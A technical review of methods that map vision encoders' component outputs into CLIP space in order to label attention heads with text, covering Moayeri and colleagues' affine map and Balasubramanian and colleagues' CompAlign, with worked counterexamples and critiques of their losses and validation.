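The mapped space also works in the opposite direction, from a vector to a word. ZeroCap, an existing method, steers the language model GPT-2 towards text that matches a given CLIP vector. An ImageNet classifier has a vector for each class, whose inner product with an image's representation gives the image's score for that class. Moayeri and colleagues mapped these class vectors from three classifiers into CLIP space and had ZeroCap complete "Image of a" with one word for each vector.

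Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then compared each word with a collage of images from the class. They labeled the word as describing the main object, a similar object or another object common in the images, or as unrelated.

| Classifier | Any answer except "unrelated" | Describes the main object |
|---|---|---|
| Swin Small | 94.5% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 71.4% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 92.2% | 60.5% |

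Moayeri and colleagues emphasise the figure of over 92%, which uses the looser measure of relevance. "Freeway" counts as relevant to the class "water tower" if a worker judged that freeways are common in pictures of water towers. The researchers consider such matches useful because they may reveal that a classifier relies on the background. They report no rate for deliberately mismatched words, so it is unclear how many of the looser matches would occur by chance. The two workers chose the same one of the four answers in only 54% of cases, but agreed on whether the word was related to the class in 89%.

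Class vectors differ from image representations in length, and mapping them unchanged gave much worse words. Moayeri and colleagues had to rescale them so that the variance of their entries matched that of the image representations used for fitting. Scale matters partly because the constant $b$ dominates the result when a vector is much shorter than those the map was fitted on, so every class maps to nearly the same vector.

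### Fitting to class labels instead

Moayeri and colleagues also trained a map without using CLIP's image vectors. They fixed the text vectors of the 1,000 ImageNet class names as a classifier and trained $W$ and $b$ so that each mapped image came closest to the text vector of its own class. This requires labelled images. They compared this method with the regression on two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of the regression minus that of the label-trained map, in points.

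| Test sets | All four encoders | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | −5.0 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| Unrelated to ImageNet | +11.2 | +14.7 | +7.7 |

The label-trained map does better on the task it was trained for and worse elsewhere. It only has to separate images of different classes, so it can lose information that doesn't help with this, such as the colour of a person's hair. The regression is penalised for every part of CLIP's vector it fails to predict, whether or not that part helps separate the classes.

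The unrelated sets covered textures, shapes, hair colour, house numbers and the 11 colour patches. Because the colour patches are one of the five sets in the average, the exact size of the 11-point advantage is somewhat uncertain. But its direction matters for describing components, because ImageNet class names leave out most of the properties that researchers look for in heads, such as colour and texture.

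Moayeri and colleagues also suggested a version that needs no images. Let $G$ be the matrix of a classifier's class vectors and $T$ the matrix of CLIP text vectors for the same class names, with one class per row. If a map satisfies $G = T W^\top$, then comparing a mapped image with the class names gives $T W^\top f_s(x) = G f_s(x)$, the classifier's original scores without its constant terms.

Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, carried out something close to this for a different purpose, which was to add new classes to a trained classifier without any images. They fit a matrix $P$ that turns the text vector of a class name into a class vector, using the classes the classifier already has:

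$$\hat P = G^\top T\,(T^\top T + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The term $\lambda I$ keeps the solution stable when there are few classes, and they set $\lambda$ to 1. Their map $P$ takes text vectors to classifier weights. The score of a class with text vector $t$ is $(Pt)^\top f_s(x) = t^\top (P^\top f_s(x))$, so the transpose $P^\top$ maps image representations into CLIP space, much as Moayeri and colleagues proposed.

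Heyden and colleagues show that a map of this kind, $\hat P$, sends to zero any direction of CLIP space that the known class names don't span, and shrinks directions that the names barely cover. On four datasets, accuracy on new classes fell as more of their text vectors lay outside the known span. A description of a head obtained this way would miss the same directions, such as a colour direction if the class names hardly varied in colour. The approach also needs a trained classifier, so it doesn't apply directly to DINO or DINOv2.

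### Newer encoders and newer targets

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), which both explain a classifier's individual decisions in words, still use the 2023 method's affine map and squared-error objective unchanged. But encoders have changed since 2023, and a linear map works less well on the newer ones outside ImageNet than the 2023 results might suggest.

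*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear layer to map the representation of DINOv2 Large into the spaces of three OpenAI CLIP models, as a baseline for its own method. The paper uses ImageNet's training images and tests zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and 11 other datasets. The table shows some of the results in percent.

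| Test set | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 mapped to it | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 mapped to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.7 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 65.6 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 48.3 | 54.7 | 59.6 | 56.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 45.0 | 34.3 | 55.2 | 37.0 |
| FER (facial expressions) | 46.4 | 27.2 | 50.0 | 24.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 55.9 | 40.4 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
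| Mean of the 11 sets other than ImageNet | 61.2 | 54.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 |

On ImageNet, retained accuracy is 102% for the smaller CLIP model and 94% for the larger one. On the other 11 datasets it averages 88% and 83%, and the losses are concentrated in textures, faces and images taken from above. The third CLIP model, a version of ViT-L/14 for larger images, has almost the same results as the larger of the first two.

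Gong and colleagues argue that the spaces of DINOv2 and CLIP differ too much for a linear function to bridge. A simpler explanation also fits their results. The map was fitted without satellite images or close-ups of faces, so it may have had no information about where they lie in CLIP space. It worked well on objects, which are abundant in ImageNet, even when they appeared as drawings or in tiny pictures. Telling these explanations apart would require fitting a map on more varied images.

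*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Stitching joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, a newer encoder trained with text in a similar way to CLIP, and also tested DINOv3 and CLIP. When they fitted a stitching layer near the end of the network on 1.1 million general images instead of images from the task, accuracy changed by less than one point in three of four comparisons and rose by two points in the fourth. However, their tests train a new classifier on top, which is more forgiving than matching CLIP's text directly.

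They also compared linear stitching layers with small neural networks on satellite images. In 24-layer networks, stitching DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 after layer 22 gave 69.6% with a linear layer and 71.8% with a two-layer network. After layer 2, the figures were 26.1% and 51.7%. So a linear map loses little near the output, where translation into CLIP space takes place, but much more in early layers. Mai and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that successful stitching may largely reflect how representations cluster, not a shared meaning. The same doubt applies to retained accuracy, as map B shows.

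A different solution is to leave the image encoder as it is and train a text encoder to match its features. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents the successor to DINOv2, does this using the average of the patch vectors alongside the class token. The Large model reaches 82.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.6% for CLIP in the same comparison. The mapped DINOv2 reached about 70%. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are different encoders, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it suggests that the frozen features contain more that text can describe than a linear map into CLIP captures. This approach requires training a new text encoder on pairs of images and text.

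### From the whole to its parts

A researcher could apply the same matrix $W^\top$ to every head's direct contribution and compare the results with text. The mapped pieces, plus the constant $b$, would add up exactly to the mapped representation, but the fit constrains only their sum.

Suppose two heads write vectors with two coordinates, where $u$ is how furry the animal in the picture is and $v$ is how blue the background is. Head 1 writes $(u, v)$ and head 2 writes $(0, -v)$, so the total is $(u, 0)$ for every image. Because the second coordinate of the total is always zero, the part of $W$ that maps it depends only on the random starting values and weight decay. Even with a perfect $R^2$, head 2 could look like a shape head if that part happens to point towards CLIP's direction for "round", or seem to do nothing if weight decay has reduced it to zero.

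The same problem can arise without exact cancellation. The exact solution uses only the covariance of whole representations, while a head's output may vary mostly in directions where the whole varies little. The data constrain the map only weakly in those directions, and its errors there barely affect the measures of fit because there is little variation to predict. The class vectors showed a milder form of this problem, since they decoded poorly until Moayeri and colleagues made them resemble the vectors used in the fit. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore fitted a separate map for each component.

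## Fitting a separate map for each component

Balasubramanian and colleagues call their method CompAlign. It gives each component $i$ its own matrix $f_i$ and fits all the matrices together, so that the mapped contributions to an image's representation add up to CLIP's vector for that image:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} f_i(c_i)\approx z_{\text{CLIP}}$$

The early layers, whose contributions the decomposition sums into $c_{\text{init}}$, count as component 0 and also get a map. DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 therefore have 66 maps each, Swin has 135 and MaxViT has 157. Fitting these maps, like fitting the single map, requires pictures but no captions or class labels. RepDecompose supplies the contributions for each picture, and CLIP's image encoder supplies the target.

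With so many matrices, many different choices give nearly the same sum, and most of them would describe the components badly. For example, a fit could multiply one head's output by 100 and shrink another's to almost nothing. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore constrain the maps.

### Two conditions on the maps

Suppose a head mainly identifies shape, so its output varies more along a shape direction than along a texture direction. After mapping, shape should still be the stronger of the two. A component that writes long vectors should also not end up looking weaker than one that writes short vectors. Balasubramanian and colleagues turn these two wishes into conditions on length:

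1. Within a component, if $\|u\|\le\|v\|$, then $\|f_i(u)\|\le\|f_i(v)\|$.
2. Between components, if $\|u\|\le\|v\|$, then $\|f_i(u)\|\le\|f_j(v)\|$ for any two maps $f_i$ and $f_j$.

Both conditions apply to all vectors $u$ and $v$, including ones that no component writes, which is stricter than the motivation requires. A map that doubled the shape direction and left texture alone would also keep shape ranked above texture in this head, but it would break the first condition.

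Their Theorem 1 states that the two conditions together force every map to satisfy $f_i^\top f_i = kI$, with the same constant $k$ for all of them. The proof takes a few lines. Let $u$ and $v$ be any two vectors of length 1. Their lengths are equal, so the second condition applies in both directions and gives $\|f_i(u)\|\le\|f_j(v)\|$ as well as $\|f_j(v)\|\le\|f_i(u)\|$. Every map must therefore send every unit vector to a vector of one common length $r$, and because the maps are linear, $\|f_i(w)\|=r\|w\|$ for any $w$. Lengths determine inner products through the identity

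$$\langle u,v\rangle=\tfrac14\left(\|u+v\|^2-\|u-v\|^2\right)$$

so $\langle f_i(u),f_i(v)\rangle=r^2\langle u,v\rangle$. In matrix form, $u^\top(f_i^\top f_i-r^2I)\,v=0$ for all $u$ and $v$. Only the zero matrix has this property, so $f_i^\top f_i=r^2I$ and $k=r^2$.

A matrix of this kind is a constant multiple of an isometry (a map that preserves lengths and angles). The published proof uses the first condition before the second, and it has a plus sign where the identity above has a minus. The plus sign is an error, because it would make the right-hand side equal $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$, which isn't an inner product, but the theorem still holds.

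### The loss and the training

CompAlign does not impose the constraint exactly. It adds a penalty for breaking it to the loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\left\|f_i^\top f_i-I\right\|_F$$

The first term is the cosine distance between the summed mapped contributions and CLIP's vector, averaged over images. The second is the orthogonality penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the penalty is zero only if every map preserves lengths. Theorem 1 allows any common $k$, while the penalty pushes $k$ toward 1. This does not worsen the fit, because multiplying all the maps by the same number leaves the cosine unchanged.

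Moayeri and colleagues' $R^2$ compares a fit with always guessing the average vector, but cosine distance has no such baseline. For example, if the CLIP vectors of two random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.5, a constant output pointing along the average vector would already reach a cosine distance of about 0.29. A low distance can therefore come partly from reproducing what all images share. TextSpan's labels depend on how a component's output varies from image to image, so reproducing what the images share does little to improve them.

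Balasubramanian and colleagues minimise the loss with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They use a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, a penalty weight of $1/768$ and at most one pass over the data. They train the maps on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation split, though they name the split only in the appendix, and later compute feature scores on the same split. They tuned the settings loosely on DeiT, using cosine similarity as the measure, and kept them for the other encoders. They note that more careful tuning might give better results, though tuning on cosine similarity can improve only the sum.

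### The loss constrains only the sum

The first term of the loss compares only totals, as the fit of a single map does. In the following example, every description is wrong even though both terms are zero.

Suppose two components output the same unit vector, (1, 0), on every image, and CLIP's vector for the images is also (1, 0), the direction of the text "a dog". Both components should then get the label "a dog". The first map rotates vectors by 60 degrees, and the second rotates them by 60 degrees in the opposite direction, so the mapped contributions are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Their sum is (1, 0), so the cosine distance to CLIP's vector is zero. The penalty is also zero because both maps are rotations. But if the text "a beach" lies along the first mapped vector and "a red ball" along the second, the components get those labels instead of "a dog".

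| Vector | Similarity to "a dog" | Similarity to "a beach" | Similarity to "a red ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1, mapped | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Component 2, mapped | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher would conclude that one component detects beaches and the other detects red balls. Any angle below 90 degrees would give the same zero loss, because the angle only shortens the sum and the cosine doesn't depend on length.

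More varied images don't help if the two components write the same vector on each image. Even when that two-dimensional vector differs from image to image, rotating one copy by +60 degrees and the other by −60 degrees always gives two vectors that add up to exactly the original. Replacing cosine distance with squared error would not reveal the mistake either.

In general, if some matrices $A_i$ satisfy $\sum_i A_i c_i=0$ on every image, then the maps $f_i+A_i$ give the same sum as the maps $f_i$. Such matrices exist whenever the output of one component is partly a linear function of the others' outputs. If the components varied independently across images, the sum would determine each map up to a common scale, given enough images. Real encoders fall between these two cases, and the ones trained on ImageNet seem to have a lot of overlap between components. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced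 the layers' contributions with their averages one layer at a time, starting from the last. The accuracy of the ImageNet-trained encoders reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced, and they concluded that these encoders store useful features redundantly across layers. When components are redundant, errors in one map can offset errors in another with almost no increase in the loss.

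Fitting the maps several times from different starting matrices and comparing the labels would show how large this problem is. If a head's label changed between fits with the same loss, the label would be a product of the fitting. The paper reports neither this comparison nor error bars.

### Preserved lengths and changed meanings

The conditions behind Theorem 1 concern only length, so a map can satisfy them perfectly and still swap one concept for another. For example, if a head's output has a variance of 9 along redness and 1 along roundness, and its map makes a quarter turn, sending $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$, then all lengths stay the same and the head's strongest direction is still its strongest. But that direction now lies along CLIP's axis for roundness, so TextSpan would label the head "a round object". Only the first term of the loss can prevent this, and it constrains only the sum of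 the mapped components.

Separate maps also change the angles between components. The two components in the dog example write identical vectors in the native space, but the angle between them is 120 degrees after mapping. The second condition preserves which component writes the longer vector but doesn't constrain the angle between the vectors. As a result, two heads that do the same thing can get different labels, and two heads that cancel each other can appear to work together.

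Direct contributions already share one space, which is a serious objection to using separate maps at all. A given vector has the same effect on DeiT's class scores whichever component wrote it. A single map likewise gives that vector the same description regardless of its source.

The weakness of the single map is an argument for fitting separate ones. In the earlier example, two heads write $(u,v)$ and $(0,-v)$, where $v$ is how blue the background is. A single map learns nothing about $v$ because $v$ cancels in the total, but separate maps can use it. If $f_1$ sends the second axis to a vector $a$ and $f_2$ sends it to a vector $b$, the mapped sum contains the term $v(a-b)$. If CLIP's vector tracks the blue of the background, choosing $a$ and $b$ so that $a-b$ points in CLIP's direction for blue can improve the fit.

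However, the fit then determines the difference between $a$ and $b$ but not either vector alone. The mapped sum would also encode how blue the background is, even though DeiT's representation doesn't contain this. When the maps differ, the mapped sum is no longer a function of the encoder's representation and can include information that the encoder cancels out. A closer match to CLIP is therefore weaker evidence of a good translation with separate maps than with a single one.

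The same applies to information that CLIP has and the encoder lacks. For example, an encoder might have a head for water but nothing that separates ducks from other animals. Ducks in ImageNet often appear on water, so mapping "water" partly onto CLIP's direction for ducks would bring the sum closer to CLIP's vector. The head would then appear to encode something about ducks. A single map can also introduce this kind of error, but separate maps can introduce a different one for each component.

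### Too few dimensions for the constraint

The dimensions of the maps also pose a problem for the theorem's constraint. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't give these dimensions or name the CLIP model that supplies the target. The target is probably the ViT-B/16 that they study alongside the other encoders, in which case DeiT's maps go from 768 dimensions to 512. The calculations below assume this and are not in the paper.

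Like the single map into this space, each of DeiT's maps sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. A vector $w$ along one of these directions can be made longer than any given vector $v$, and the first condition then requires $\|f_i(v)\|\le\|f_i(w)\|=0$. The only map that meets the conditions is therefore the one that sends every vector to zero.

The penalty therefore has a minimum above zero. On each of the 256 lost directions, $f_i^\top f_i$ is 0 where the identity matrix is 1, so $f_i^\top f_i-I$ has an eigenvalue of −1. The Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so it can't fall below $\sqrt{256}=16$. A map reaches this minimum when it preserves lengths exactly on the remaining 512 directions. Over 66 maps, the minimum adds $66\times16/768\approx1.4$ to the loss, far more than the cosine distance of 0.17 that the fitted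 DeiT maps reach.

A constant can't influence the fit by itself. But the Frobenius norm in the loss isn't squared, so the floor makes the penalty much less sensitive to distortions. Suppose a map stretches one of the 512 remaining directions:

| Stretch along one direction | Deviation in $f_i^\top f_i$ | Added penalty if the minimum were 0 | Added penalty with the floor at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 10% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.0014 |
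| to double | 3 | 3 | 0.28 |

The last column is $\sqrt{256+\delta^2}-16$, where $\delta$ is the deviation. Once the penalty is multiplied by $\lambda$, a 10% stretch of one direction in one map adds about two millionths to the loss, so a tiny improvement in cosine distance would offset it. The penalty still discourages large distortions, but it allows many small ones.

Two changes would avoid this. One is to penalise $f_if_i^\top-I$, a 512 by 512 matrix. The same maps minimise this penalty, but its minimum is zero. The other is to square the norm, as in the penalty that *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) describes for a small classifier on top of CLIP.

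The problem is less severe for attention heads because each DeiT head can write in only about 64 directions. Its map could place all 256 lost directions among the roughly 700 that the head never uses, and the conditions would then hold for every vector the head can produce. However, the penalty is equally low whichever directions the map loses. If these were random, the map would remove a third of the squared length of the head's output on average. The cosine term discourages this only along directions that help to predict CLIP's vector, so the head's output along other directions could shrink without affecting the fit. The MLP blocks and $c_{\text{init}}$ don't have the 64-direction limit, so their maps must discard part of these components' outputs unless the outputs happen to leave 256 directions unused.

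A penalty on only the directions a head uses would fit the purpose better. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which interprets CLIP's heads from their weights without images, isolates each head's slice of the output matrix. The same slice in DeiT, adjusted for the learned scale of the final LayerNorm, gives the directions the head can write in. If the columns of $U_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the penalty becomes $\|U_i^\top f_i^\top f_iU_i-I\|_F$. It can reach zero because $U_i$ has at most 64 columns and CLIP space has 512 dimensions. Similarly, *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* favors penalizing a layer's activations over its weights when researchers want to interpret the activations.

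### How many numbers the images have to determine

With a target of 512 dimensions, the maps contain the following quantities. Swin's native space has 1,024 dimensions, and the other encoders' have 768.

| Encoder | Maps | Numbers to fit | Coefficients per CLIP coordinate | Lowest possible penalty per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, DINO, DINOv2 | 66 | 26.0 million | 50,688 | 16 |
| Swin | 135 | 70.8 million | 138,240 | 22.6 |
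| MaxViT | 157 | 61.7 million | 120,576 | 16 |

The 50,000 fitting images provide 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million target values, slightly fewer than the number of coefficients in DeiT's maps. Even for the smallest encoders, the maps have more coefficients per CLIP coordinate than there are images. A regression with that many independent predictors could fit any target exactly, including random noise.

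The predictors aren't all independent, though, because each head writes in only about 64 directions. DeiT's 60 heads have about 60 × 64 = 3,840 directions between them, its five MLP blocks have up to another 3,840, and $c_{\text{init}}$ has 768. That makes about 8,400 usable coefficients per coordinate, with about six images for each. Six images per coefficient is enough to rule out complete memorisation, but Moayeri and colleagues had more than 1,600 when they fitted a single map from a source of the same width.

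Stopping after one pass reduces memorisation further, since each image influences the maps only once, but the maps may also stop well short of the best fit. Where the images barely constrain part of a map, the final values depend on the starting matrix and the penalty. Fitting on ImageNet's training split, which has about 25 times as many images, would be an easy way to test how much this matters. No number of images would resolve the ambiguity between redundant components.

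The orthogonality constraint removes little freedom from a head's map. An unrestricted matrix that maps 64 dimensions to 512 has 64 × 512 = 32,768 free parameters. Requiring it to preserve lengths and angles removes 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 of them and leaves 30,688, or 94%. The constraint keeps the head's outputs in the same arrangement relative to each other, but that arrangement can still have almost any orientation in CLIP space.

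### What the penalty achieves

Keeping that arrangement is still useful. If a head writes similar vectors for two images, an isometry keeps them similar. If nearly all the variance in a head's output lies along one axis, the same is true after mapping, so a researcher can trust that the head has a narrow role even if its label is wrong. In the redness example, the quarter turn changes the label but keeps the 9 to 1 ratio between the head's two axes.

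The penalty also keeps the fit from relying on minor directions. Without it, a map could amplify a direction along which a head barely varies a hundredfold because it happens to correlate with something in CLIP's vector, and the head's label would then reflect only a tiny part of its output. An unrestricted fit could also enlarge $c_{\text{init}}$ to make up for errors in the later maps, and the mapped contributions would no longer show which components matter most. The penalty discourages both, since stretching one direction a hundredfold adds nearly 10,000 to the norm even with the floor.

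Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the penalty on DeiT by setting $\lambda$ to zero. With the penalty, the average cosine distance to CLIP was 0.17 rather than 0.18, and the labels agreed slightly more often with those from DeiT's own classifier. On the images used for fitting, no set of maps can have a lower cosine distance than the best unpenalised set. So if the difference isn't noise, either the distances were measured on other images, where the penalty reduced overfitting, or the unpenalised fit hadn't finished after one pass. In both cases, the penalty would be helping the fit as well as the geometry.

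A single unrestricted map reached 0.23. Separate maps include the single map as a special case, so they should fit the fitting images at least as well even if they don't describe components better. The comparison leaves out a single map with the orthogonality penalty, which would come closest to preserving the lengths within each component and the angles between components. Without that test, it's unclear whether describing components well requires separate maps.

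## Attaching words and scores to components

CompAlign maps a component's outputs into CLIP space, where a researcher can compare them with text. The researcher can run TextSpan on each component to get a list of labels, or choose a property, such as colour, and score how strongly each component represents it.

### TextSpan on mapped contributions

TextSpan works on mapped contributions exactly as it does on the heads of CLIP, repeatedly selecting the text along which a component's outputs vary most. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran it on DeiT with the names of the ImageNet classes as the candidate texts. DeiT's own classifier has a vector for every class, so they could also run TextSpan in native space, without any map, and use the result as the correct answer. They published the top ten names for one randomly chosen component:

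| Method | Top ten class names |
|---|---|
| Native space, no map | wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub, dining table |
| CompAlign | filing cabinet, snorkel, bakery, bathtub, dining table, red wolf, gyromitra, shoji screen, Norwich Terrier, bookstore |

Three names are the same, and "filing cabinet" and "bookstore" fit the theme of furniture and interiors. Over all components, an average of 18.5% of names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the orthogonality penalty and 8% for a single unrestricted map. Ten names picked at random from 1,000 would match about 1% of the time, so the mapped labels are informative. But more than four in five differ from the native ones, although some of these are near-synonyms.

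"Red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier" look out of place in this list, and there are two possible reasons besides a bad map. First, a label describes a whole axis, so TextSpan may select "red wolf" because animals lie at the opposite end from furniture. Second, the tenth label represents only what is left of a text's vector after nine subtractions, which may have little to do with the text's meaning.

### How the list of texts limits the answer

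TextSpan always returns as many texts as the researcher requests, even if none of them suits the component. The toy head from the first section, whose outputs had a variance of 9 along redness and 1 along roundness, shows what can go wrong. With "a red image" on the list, TextSpan selected that text and then "a round object". Without it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. "A tomato", with the vector (0.8, 0.6), has a variance of 6.12 and "a round object" has 1, so TextSpan selects "a tomato".
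2. Removing the tomato direction turns the vector of "a round object" from (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.64). Its variance is now 2.48, so it comes second.

The labels "a tomato" and "a round object" suggest that a head responds to round things, even though 90% of its variance is in colour. They still explain all of the variance, because the head's output varies within a plane that contains both label directions, and any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it. The share of variance explained therefore doesn't show that the labels are misleading.

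*From Weights to Concepts* describes a similar failure in which a direction for "a red apple" gets the label "apple" or "red", depending on which text is closer. It instead describes a direction as a sum of several texts with nonnegative weights, preferring texts that are related to one another. This can recover "red" plus "apple", but only if both are on the list.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much the choice of text list matters for CLIP by measuring ImageNet accuracy after projecting each head's output onto the texts selected for it. Their list of 3,498 ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words, regardless of how many texts were selected per head. A list of 28,767 sentences about the ImageNet classes did better than the ChatGPT sentences with few texts per head, but about the same with 60. Like explained variance, this accuracy depends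 on the directions the texts span, not on whether the texts describe the heads well.

The labels also partly reflect how the researchers built the list. Their prompt to ChatGPT gave "Wildlife in their natural habitat" as an example phrase, and this phrase is among the top five labels of a head in layer 21 of CLIP's Large model. Seven of the 16 heads in that layer have a named place among their top five labels, but only two have places for all five. Some of the places in the other five heads may appear because the list has so many place names that one of them lies close to almost any leftover direction.

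*From What to How* (2025) notes that earlier explanations of CLIP relied on predefined sets of concepts that people expect to find. This is a particular worry for DINOv2, because nothing in its training favoured properties that people put into words. A component that responds to a pattern that has no common name would still get ten labels.

TextSpan produces a list of texts for each head but leaves the researcher to infer the head's role from them. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) proposes a score for how well a head's texts agree with the concept assigned to that head.

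### Ranking components instead of naming them

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component may encode several properties and that several components may encode the same property, so they don't give each component a single role. In Swin and MaxViT, no individual component responds strongly to any property, but several together can encode one well. TextSpan ranks texts within one component, so it doesn't show which of DeiT's 65 components matter most for location.

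Their feature score is a number for each pair of a component and a property. Sorting the components by their scores for one property gives a component ordering, and sorting the properties by their scores for one component gives a feature ordering. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose example texts for the property, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" for pattern, and encode them with CLIP.
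2. Orthogonalise the text vectors, which means replacing them with perpendicular directions $q_1,\dots,q_k$ that span the same space. Without this step, whatever the texts have in common would count several times.
3. For every image, take the inner product of each direction with the component's mapped contribution, and with the sum of all mapped contributions.
4. For each direction, compute the correlation between the two sets of inner products across images.
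5. Average the $k$ correlations.

As a formula, with $x$ running over the images of ImageNet's validation split:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\operatorname{corr}_x\left(\langle f_i(c_i(x)),\,q_j\rangle,\ \Big\langle \sum_m f_m(c_m(x)),\,q_j\Big\rangle\right)$$

### The score with two texts and four images

Suppose CLIP space has three coordinates, the third of which is roundness, and the property is colour. The text "red color" is at (1, 0, 0) and "yellow color" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0). To orthogonalise them, we keep the first vector and subtract from the second the part that lies along the first, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0). After scaling this to length 1, the directions are $q_1$ = (1, 0, 0) and $q_2$ = (0, 1, 0).

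| Image | Sum of all mapped contributions | One component's mapped contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (−2, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 4 | (−2, −1, −2) | (−1, −1, −3) |

Neither direction has a roundness part, so the third coordinates have no effect. Along $q_1$, the sum gives 2, 2, −2, −2 and the component gives 1, 1, −1, −1, so their correlation is 1. Along $q_2$, the sum gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and the component gives 1, 1, −1, −1, so their correlation is 0. The component's score for colour is 0.5.

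The score also depends on which perpendicular directions are used to span the space, because it is an average of correlations. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness. In the example, starting with "yellow color" instead of "red color" changes the directions to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The correlations become 0.83 and 0.94, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.88, although the texts, images and vectors are the same. The published pseudocode doesn't specify how to orthogonalise. Some methods don't depend on the order of the texts, but they still have to pick one set of directions among many.

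Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of a component's output. If the component's output were a hundred times smaller, its score would still be 0.5, although it would barely affect the representation. A component with a very small output can therefore rank near the top if that output correlates strongly with the total.

Finally, the component is part of the total, so the natural baseline for its score is above zero. If all 66 terms of DeiT's sum varied independently and by equal amounts, each would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{66}\approx0.12$ with the total along every direction, and would therefore score 0.12 for every property.

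### Agreement with a CLIP-based reference

To validate the score, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared it with a second number for each component and property. For a text $s$ with CLIP vector $y_s$, they computed the cosine similarity between $y_s$ and the component's mapped contribution, and between $y_s$ and CLIP's own image vector. The reference is the correlation of these two similarities across images, averaged over the property's $k$ texts:

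$$\mathrm{ref}(i,p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s}\operatorname{corr}_x\left(\cos(f_i(c_i(x)),\,y_s),\ \cos(z_{\text{CLIP}}(x),\,y_s)\right)$$

A component has a high reference value if it ranks images for "forest", "beach" and so on much as CLIP does. The orderings from the score were then compared with those from the reference using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

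| Encoder | Component orderings | Feature orderings | Weakest property (component ordering) | Strongest property (component ordering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 | texture, 0.563 | location, 0.818 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 | texture, 0.657 | location, 0.833 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 | shape, 0.510 | animal, 0.875 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 | texture, 0.720 | location, 0.912 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 | shape, 0.797 | animal, 0.911 |

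The component figures are averages over seven properties. Animal and location have the two highest values in all five encoders. Texture and shape, which researchers often look for in heads, have the lowest values.

In every encoder except DINOv2, the component orderings agree better with the reference than the feature orderings do. The score is therefore better for finding which components carry a property such as location than for deciding which property a given component mainly carries. One possible reason is that scores for different properties aren't on the same scale, since each averages over a different number of directions.

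### How independent the reference is

The score and the reference both use the mapped contributions $f_i(c_i)$ and the same texts. The score compares a component with the sum of the mapped contributions, while the reference compares it with CLIP's vector, but CompAlign trained the maps to make that sum point in the same direction as CLIP's vector. If that alignment were perfect, the two numbers would differ only in the orthogonalisation and in cosine similarity's division by vector lengths.

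An error in the maps therefore affects the score and the reference alike. In an earlier example, two components write the same vector on every image, and their maps rotate it by 60 degrees in opposite directions, so the mapped sum is exactly the original vector. In native space each component agrees perfectly with the total, so both should score 1. If the vectors spread evenly in all directions and the two texts are perpendicular, each rotated component scores 0.5, and the reference is also 0.5. The score and the reference match, but both are 0.5 too low.

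The rank correlations show that the mapped sum can stand in for CLIP's image vector, and that a few orthogonalised directions give roughly the same ranking as the individual texts. They provide no evidence that a component with a high location score encodes location in DeiT's own space. It is also unclear why one would prefer the score to the reference, which needs only the CLIP vectors that CompAlign already uses for training.

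The reference also depends on CLIP alone to determine what an image shows. If CLIP's similarity to "rough texture" is a poor guide to whether a surface is rough, components that make the same mistakes will match the reference better. The low values for texture could mean that either the score or the reference works badly for texture. Human labels would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, the RIVAL10 images that Moayeri and colleagues used have labels for properties such as "patterned", so a researcher could check whether a component with a high pattern score separates patterned objects from others.

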